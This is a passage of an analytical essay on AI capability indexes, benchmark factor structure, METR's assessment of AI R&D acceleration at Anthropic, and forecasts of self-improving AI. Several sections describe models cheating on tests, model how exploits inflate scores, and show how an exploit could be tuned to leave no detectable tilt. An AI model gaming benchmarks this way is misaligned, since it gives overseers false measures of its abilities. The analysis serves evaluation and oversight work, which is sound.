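Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, using a computer to find the values that best match all the known scores. This works because some models have taken more than one test. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, and Epoch can then compare models that never took the same test. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power. Epoch then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and converts every other value to match.

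Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They accept that no single number captures what a model can do, but wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on tests with more than 40 scores, and 71% on tests with more than 25.

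Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier. Among models without reasoning, the rate was about 6 points a year. The highest score in those data was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

### One factor or several

Studies of language models usually find a strong general factor, but disagree about how much other factors matter. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next piece of text. Two larger studies in 2024 found that a single factor explained most of the variation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied base models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Ilić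 and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates. More recently, Krakauer found one dominant factor, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
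| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first factor, about 97% by three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different statistical methods and, more importantly, different tests. Three of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured factual knowledge and correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac note that such similarity may have inflated their general factor. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* also warns that many current tests measure the same thing. A high percentage may therefore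 reflect a narrow choice of tests as much as a general ability.

Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model fitted their small sample rather poorly, though a second method gave similar results. They also found that language models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. A single number would hide this trade-off. If a similar trade-off occurred in a self-improvement loop, the index could rise while some ability that few tests cover declined.

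In Epoch's own data, the first component accounts for only about half of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names a borderline second component after Anthropic's Claude models, which took the top five places on it. Models that score high on this component are good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms the pattern for programming in newer models, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. Anthropic has concentrated on programming, so the second component probably reflects the company's priorities.

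Krakauer looked for narrower factors by subtracting the general one from the scores. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which Krakauer reads as evidence of separate groups of skills beneath the general factor. I don't think the average is much evidence of that. When five tests count about equally towards the general factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The two clearly positive correlations are more informative. They were between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and programming.

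### Scores that rise together because time passes

Even unrelated skills will appear to share a factor if they all improve over the same years. Suppose companies work on ten unrelated skills, and each improves by 10 points a year. Each model's score on each skill also varies randomly and independently around this trend, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a study covers models released evenly over four years, any two skills will have a correlation of about 0.84, and the first component will account for 86% of the variation. If all the models come from a single year, the correlation falls to 0.25 and the share to 33%.

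Real tests have the same problem. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 tests and found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, and 0.68 between tests from different fields. But it warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. METR's measure of task length, for example, includes models from 2019 to 2025, and the oldest would score lowest on almost any test.

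Krakauer tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time doesn't explain the whole factor. Training compute may explain some of the rest, because a large model and a small one released on the same day also differ on nearly every test. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, the general factor rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the usual factor models mistake a model's scale for a capability.

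More compute could improve one general ability or many separate ones at once, and Epoch points out that test scores would look much the same either way. Forecasters disagree about how far skills generalise, and a strong single factor doesn't settle the question.

Comparing models from a short period would help, but few of them have scores on all the same tests. On four tests, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. This might mean that models have become more specialised since reasoning models appeared. But four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer also says that the later sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

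### An exploit that works on every test

Cheating can also make scores rise together. Suppose a model has a true capability of 0 and takes three tests with a steepness of 1 and difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. It has an exploit that turns 30% of its failures into passes, perhaps by finding answers that the test software has left in memory. Anyone who takes the scores at face value can run the formula backwards to infer the model's capability:

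inferred C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

| Difficulty of the test | Honest score | Score with the exploit | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 27% | 49% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 12% | 38% | 1.53 |

All three tests make the model look more capable than it is. A single-number index would put its capability at about 1.03. An honest model with that capability would average 51% on the three tests, the same as the cheating model.

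The size of the error in ECI points depends on how steep the tests are. If all three were as steep as ARC-AGI, the false gain would be about 5 points, or four months of recent progress at the frontier. If they were as shallow as WeirdML, it would be about 13 points, or 11 months. An exploit that worked on only one of the index's 41 tests would cause a much smaller error.

This calculation treats the difficulties as known, but Epoch estimates them from the same scores. If every model had always used the exploit equally, the tests would mostly look easier, and the gaps between models would change less. Cheating distorts the index most when some models do it more than others, or when it becomes more common over time. The rates Gray Swan reported in December ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, although its scenarios are not the tests in the index. In an extreme case, models could have the same ability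 and differ only in how often they cheat. Their scores on different tests would still be correlated, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor that measured cheating.

The exploit adds most on the hardest test because there are more failures to convert. If it works on a share f of failures, the formula gives:

inferred C = ln((e^C + f × e^D) ÷ (1 − f))

On very easy tests, a 30% exploit raises the inferred capability by only 0.36. On very hard tests, a model whose honest score would be close to zero scores about 30% however hard the test is, so its inferred capability rises one for one with the test's difficulty. A company that used the index as a training reward would therefore give the largest rewards for exploits that work on hard tests, where honest progress is also slowest.

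### How the exploit might show

The same pattern can be used to detect the exploit. A model that doesn't cheat and has a capability of 1.03 should score 74%, 51% and 27% on the three tests. The cheating model scores 65%, 49% and 38%, which is too low on the easiest test and too high on the hardest. A real gain in a single general ability would produce the same inferred capability on all three tests, apart from random variation.

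The difference would be easy to miss with only three tests. Epoch's method initially assumes that scores typically vary by around 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, then adjusts this for each test, so a score 11 points too high on one hard test wouldn't stand out. A consistent pattern of such deviations across many tests would be more convincing.

Models that don't cheat can produce the tilt too. Guessing has the same effect as the exploit, since a model that guesses on a test with four options correctly answers about a quarter of the questions it would otherwise miss. Test designers know the rate for guessing and can subtract it, but they don't know the rate for an exploit they haven't found. A specialist can also produce the tilt by doing surprisingly well on hard tests in its own field.

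An exploit could also leave no tilt if it worked less often on harder tests. If it turned 46% of failures into passes on the easiest test, 32% on the middle one and 17% on the hardest, every test would give an inferred capability of exactly 1, and no analysis of these three scores could distinguish the cheating model from an honest one. But several experiments found more cheating on harder tasks, which is some reason to expect a steeper tilt instead.

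A new test on which the exploit doesn't work is more reliable. If the test has difficulty 1, the model's index value of 1.03 predicts a score of 51%, but with its true capability of 0 it would score 27%. One low score might only mean that the model is weak in that field, but low scores in several fields would suggest that its index value was too high.

### What a rising index shows

A lineage could produce a steady rise in the index without any gain in ability. Suppose its true capability stays at 0, but each successor finds exploits that work on a further 10% of failures. On a test of difficulty 1, the results would be:

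| Generation | Failures turned into passes | Score | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 34% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 20% | 42% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 30% | 49% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 40% | 56% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 63% | 1.55 |

The inferred capability rises by about 0.3 every generation, so its chart would be almost a straight line. This is misdirected gain, but it would look the same as real gain on the chart. In a stall, the line would rise once and then stay flat.

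The real index is unlikely to be rising mainly for this reason. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which limits companies' ability to choose flattering results. A general factor can also predict results on unfamiliar kinds of tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it closely predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. If scores on the simpler tests had come mostly from tricks specific to those tests, the prediction should have failed.

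But Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests, which makes the index overestimate their models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Krakauer describes a feedback loop, absent from human testing, in which companies know the tests and build their next models to do well on them. Some of this work teaches useful skills and some only raises scores, but the index counts both.

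The frontier trend also can't slope downward, because Epoch draws its line through models that set a record when they came out. After Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no model in the data broke the record through mid-August. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6, while the trend line had reached 164.5 by the end of that period. The gap is well within the uncertainty, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown. Changes of pace are also hard to detect. In simulations with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues' method falsely detected one 38% of the time.

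ECI points also don't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could handle, by METR's measure. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean tasks about seven times as long each year. But this only relates one set of test results to another, and cheating has already made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol almost useless.

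The choice of what counts as one test also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a test into two halves of similar difficulty would give it about twice the weight in the index, even though no model had answered any new questions. The index can't include work that nobody has tested, and a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scores fields such as mathematics and programming separately, but it rescales each set of scores to match the general index. These scores can therefore show that a model is unusually strong in a field for its overall level, but not whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in everything else.

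## Measured acceleration at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the code, and each company tracks its progress with an internal capability index. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's index had been rising about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind's had kept its old pace. Anthropic's case matters more to the question of cheating, because an outside evaluator examined it at length and because an index can rise faster for several reasons besides better models.

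### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team at the company, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of the information it received, which also includes pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, and forecasts for a future model.

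Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to. For those models, it relied on Anthropic's records and on what researchers told it. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

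The larger limitation is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it explained that these details could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The missing evidence might not settle the matter anyway, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

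### How much faster the index rose

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
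| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means the past year brought almost two years of progress at the old pace, while a rate of 1.1 means it brought only about five extra weeks of progress.

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This assumption matters more as scores approach their maximum. In Epoch's formula, a rise from 88% to 95% on a test counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. If the last few questions are harder than the formula assumes, or have wrong answer keys, the top of the scale could be badly stretched or squeezed. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to saturation,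 the point at which models answer nearly every question correctly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

METR therefore based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Some of the evidence for this conclusion is redacted, so outsiders can't check it as well as they can check the 1.9 figure.

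Anthropic had earlier put the figure at about 1.7, and according to Mowshowitz, adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Those models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview brought a single jump and that progress then continued at its old speed. The newer models are also evidence against one form of cheating, in which a lineage finds one exploit and then stalls. Its scores would jump and then stay flat, but Anthropic's kept rising.

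### Two readings of the gap

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations. One is that the index scores for Anthropic's models before October 2025 were too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.4 may be nearer the truth. The other is that Anthropic progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate any acceleration measured against that period even if every score were accurate.

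The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If so, scores from heavily tuned models could distort the combined estimate, and the figure based on Anthropic's models might describe Anthropic more accurately.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, raises a less flattering possibility, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch uses. This is compatible with METR's second explanation, because a company could tune lightly to public tests and heavily to its own. Comparing models on tests that neither Anthropic nor its competitors had seen would help decide between the explanations.

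### Whether tuning or cheating could produce the curve

If a company's tuning had always added the same number of points, say five, to every model's result, the index would be five points higher throughout but would not rise any faster. Tuning or cheating could explain the acceleration only if it had grown since October 2025 and kept growing.

We can estimate how much cheating that would take. Suppose Anthropic's true pace stayed at 14 points a year, Epoch's recent rate for the best models. If an index rose 1.9 times as fast, almost 13 of the points it gained in a year would be false. In the earlier example of an exploit that works on every test, turning 30% of failures into passes added about 13 points if all the tests were as shallow as WeirdML. On a test that a model could honestly pass 27% of the time, this means cheating successfully in 22% of all attempts. If the tests were steeper,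 adding 13 points would take far more cheating.

Anthropic's models don't seem to cheat often. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 each tried to cheat in fewer than one run in ten. Those tests used cybersecurity tasks rather than the tasks behind AECI, but the results show no sign of a steep rise in cheating. If cheating has become rarer, the index understates the improvement.

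Saturation weakens this argument, however. If a model can honestly pass 90% of a shallow test, successful cheating in only about 6% of attempts would add the same 13 points, provided that each cheat replaces a failure. A low rate of cheating can therefore matter much more on a nearly saturated test than on a hard one. Rerunning the analysis with other assumptions can show how sensitive the index is to them, but it can't detect cheating that is already in the scores. Detecting that requires reading the transcripts or using a different kind of evidence.

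Some of that evidence may be in the redacted material. For example, a model can't improve its pretraining metrics by rewriting a programming test, so faster progress on those metrics would be hard to attribute to cheating on benchmarks. METR saw such metrics, but the public can't tell how much they contributed to its conclusion.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a public check that doesn't depend on the index. It describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

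This suggests that the newer model is more useful for AI research, not only better at benchmarks. But the evidence comes from only one task, and running time is also a score that an agent might improve by cheating. The similarity between 1.8 and 1.9 means little, because one figure compares people using two models and the other compares a company's progress in two periods.

Increased tuning could therefore explain part of the acceleration on Anthropic's index, especially near the top of saturated tests. It is less likely to explain all of it, because the redacted evidence also persuaded most of METR's team and the pilot found a gain in actual work.

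### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

An index can also rise faster because people have a good idea. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a new kind of model that people developed. More compute can have the same effect. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that unusually large amounts of compute explained the Mythos jump, in which case progress might slow again. METR had access to Anthropic's compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

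METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all progress. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would move at 1.2 times the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would be today without AI.

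Anthropic made the second comparison in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

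The difference between "almost" and "roughly" twofold acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment and whose own extrapolation from it is much more dramatic, thinks the company already has. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but find it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.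 The index alone can't settle whether a threshold has been crossed, because reasonable analyses of it range from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains in their own work, saying that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May 2026, it had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

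Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, models would improve less than 12 times faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model that Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers working 12 times faster would then make discoveries about 3.5 times faster. The effect on capability would be smaller still, because capability also depends on the size of the training run, which faster researchers don't change.

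Counting code has a similar problem, because the count rises without any gain in research if agents write longer programs for the same job. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, nevertheless infers that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The inference assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.

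According to one researcher, coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and with AI they try far more ideas. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and somebody must decide what to try next.

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear goals and checkable results, so an index built from them is little evidence of how well a model chooses a research direction or recognises that a surprising result is worth pursuing. Anthropic does report progress on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, with a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Those are still coding tasks, and scores on loosely specified tasks depend more on the grader's judgement.

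### Google DeepMind's steady index

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The last figure helps explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research very much. If people had to do as much work as before on 88% of changes and none on the rest, they could complete only about 14% more changes in the same time. The real gain should be larger, since AI presumably saves time on many of the 88% as well, but human attention still limits how many changes can be made.

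This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, because Google counted how often a person had to take part and Anthropic counted who wrote the code. Anthropic's engineers direct and review Claude's work, so the two companies' practices may be more alike than one would guess from the percentages.

One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, did score above Google DeepMind's trend. The company credited more compute and organisational investment, not AI that does research. Argon is an example of why METR had to look at compute before attributing Anthropic's acceleration to AI. It also shows that a model can be well above its own company's trend and still be behind its competitors, since FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Argon debuted in only ninth place on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

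Google may have gained less from AI partly because it started later with the most useful tools. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), a DeepMind employee who had worked on model training said Google did not prioritise agentic coding while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT. One employee's account can't establish the cause, and the two companies' indexes may differ in ways that affect the comparison.

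Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, sounded much more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

This may not contradict the October statement. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal while the index rises at its usual rate. Faster releases don't always mean faster progress, since a company can spread the same improvement over more models. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But the October account is more informative because it includes a trend and a figure for human involvement, while "a major factor" could mean anything from a modest saving of time to most of the improvement.

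### People still choose what counts as better

Neither company is training a model solely to produce better successors. Staff at both companies decide what the next model should be good at, which tests to run, how much computing power to spend and whether to release the result. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could come soon. Nothing in METR's published findings or Google's statements suggests that either company rewards a model based on the index score of the successor it helped build.

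Exploits can still survive when people do the selecting. Suppose Claude prepares a dataset that accidentally contains benchmark questions. A model trained on it scores higher, and a researcher who looks only at the score keeps the dataset. Another researcher may later find the contamination and remove it. But if AI lets a team try ten times as many ideas and the team keeps those with the best scores, the team selects more strongly for whatever raises scores. Each researcher also has more results to check.

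## The forecast that automated research will only raise test scores

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even if AI companies fully automate their own research, their models won't soon surpass people at everything else. In Reed's view, an AI that improves itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would only appear to be approaching superintelligence, meaning ability beyond the best people in every field. Most of what it gained would be skill at the benchmarks. Reed expects superintelligence to come instead from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

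### Why practice has to come from outside

Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Reed argues that models, too, become good at whatever their developers let them practise, and denies that a single growing ability, like the g of human intelligence testing, lifts all their skills together. This would explain why a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it was far from able to work as a lawyer, and could still lose at tic-tac-toe. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, which says one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct one observed failure in a leading model.

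Companies' focus on code is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may expect other skills to be cheaper to build once AI does the research. AI could also take over building training environments, and a thousand agents might build a thousand of them in a week. But the agents would need to know what good performance looks like in each field.

Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the necessary data, which for most work has never existed in a usable form. The internet is full of advice about running a company or negotiating, but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. For other kinds of work, Reed compares the situation to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that without the internet, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to get models to program as well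 as they do today.

Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap, partly because AI researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated skill was the real one. SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from Python projects, already has this difficulty. According to Reed, the people who maintain those projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. They would accept the rest, so the score has some meaning, but it would be more useful to know whether the number of acceptable solutions rises with the score.

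Reed's other reason, which Reed calls more speculative, is the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that some information doesn't exist until people make choices. For example, nobody can know in advance what customers will pay for a product they have never seen, even with the most powerful simulator. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed plans for weeks before each game, but the plans fail within minutes because the other players have their own plans.

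The argument from Hayek works best for selling, politics and negotiation. It is less convincing for designing a battery, where the answer depends on physics and a laboratory can find it by experiment. Reed's examples include curing Alzheimer's disease, which would require experiments and patients but not much of a market. An AI in a data centre would still have to wait for the results, so the broader point about needing contact with the world still holds.

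The isolated data centre is also an idealisation, because AI companies sell their models while they automate their research and can learn from customers who agree to share data. Reed accepts this and concludes that organisations with detailed records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise.

### A useless score without a cheat

Reed, like people who worry about cheating, predicts that scores will rise faster than ability, but Reed's argument doesn't depend on the model cheating. Suppose a loop trains a model to manage a simulated company whose customers care only about price. The model could learn to run that company very well without reading hidden answers or tampering with the timer. It would then fail in a real market where customers also care about reliability.

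Engineers could read every transcript and find only honest work, with no exploit to close. A held-out test using new companies from the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the new customers would also care only about price. The designers would have to learn from real customers that something was missing, and then change the simulator.

Protecting the evaluator therefore does little against this problem, though it is still necessary. The kitchen robot that parked at a supposedly reachable distance failed in a similar way, but people could find the fault because they could see its arm miss. Reed is concerned about a loop that works on tasks whose real results nobody inside it can see.

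### From automated coding to everything else

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, makes the opposite forecast. Its main assumption, as Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* summarises it, is that very strong coding agents mature into research agents that understand experiments better, and that this speeds up AI research. The faster research produces better agents, which speed it up again. In Reed's summary of the scenario, full automation of coding leads within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task".

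Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, have since become more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they start from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's estimates for Anthropic imply, which is about five months ahead of the scenario. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team without AI.

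| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's usefulness per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
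| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The methods are less independent than they appear in the table, since most rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. The most aggressive earlier forecast by Lifland and colleagues, less than three months old, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. Such a surprise is a reason both to revise the forecast and to check the measurement. METR itself would not have been surprised by a much smaller overall acceleration.

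The step from a superhuman AI researcher to the automation of all white-collar work matters most for Reed's argument. The methods in the table mainly estimate when AI will take over AI research. They don't test whether that AI would then learn law or management without practising them.

### What a doubling implies

Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must provide all the extra progress. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute half, algorithmic progress must triple for total progress to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, their progress must rise to 2.5 times its old rate.

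Cotra allows for discovery becoming 2 to 3 times as fast. In Cotra's model, discovery grows with the square root of labour, so this requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported, although both figures are very rough.

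If AI's help grows with capability, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. But if algorithms used to provide half of all progress, quadrupling the old pace would require algorithmic progress to be seven times as fast, and therefore 49 times as much labour, even before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. To double the pace once more, AI's help would have to grow to about five times its present level. That may be possible, since copies of a model are easier to add than people, but a year is a short time for that much growth.

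In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research. However, Davidson finds the new evidence only moderately strong for the further conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the view that labour hardly matters, but a shortage could still come later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which faster researchers can't make cheaper.

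An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, the feedback from AI improving AI could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, even without more computers.

Reed's argument doesn't rule out the feedback loop Davidson describes, in which a higher capability index leads to more research labour, more total effort and then a still higher index. AI research may be the best example of work that a system can practise inside a data centre, since the system can train a small model and measure the result there. The loop could continue while the index became a poorer guide to work outside the laboratory.

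### Learning more from less

The main reply to Reed is that automated researchers would discover better ways for models to learn, which would help in every field. People need far fewer examples than language models do. A model that learned at least as efficiently as a person could be deployed knowing little about a job and master it within days.

Reed has two answers. First, gains in efficiency don't help when there are no data. Second, researchers would struggle to choose the best learning method without varied real problems to test it on. Reed points out that evolution had such problems when it produced human learning.

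The first answer is correct for a sealed data centre, but it doesn't help much in predicting what happens in the weeks after a model is released. Suppose a model needs a million recorded cases to master a job, and its first customers supply 100 a day. Collecting them would take 27 years. If better learning cut the requirement to 1,000 cases, the model would still need real use, as Reed argues, but collecting the cases would take only ten days.

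Some feedback can't arrive that quickly. A company may not know for years whether a merger or a drug was a success, and even an efficient learner has to wait to find out. To choose a learning method, a laboratory can test candidates on plenty of unfamiliar problems, including new games, programming languages and areas of mathematics. Nobody knows whether the method that does best on those would also do best at management. Reed's second answer therefore raises a reasonable doubt, but it doesn't show that the approach would fail.

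Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer whom Reed credits with a version of the same argument, no longer expects a long delay. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he gives AI's progress in fields with checkable answers as one reason he changed his mind. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His change of mind shows that someone can accept the importance of real-world practice and still expect rapid progress, though it isn't itself evidence that progress will be rapid.

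### Progress with friction

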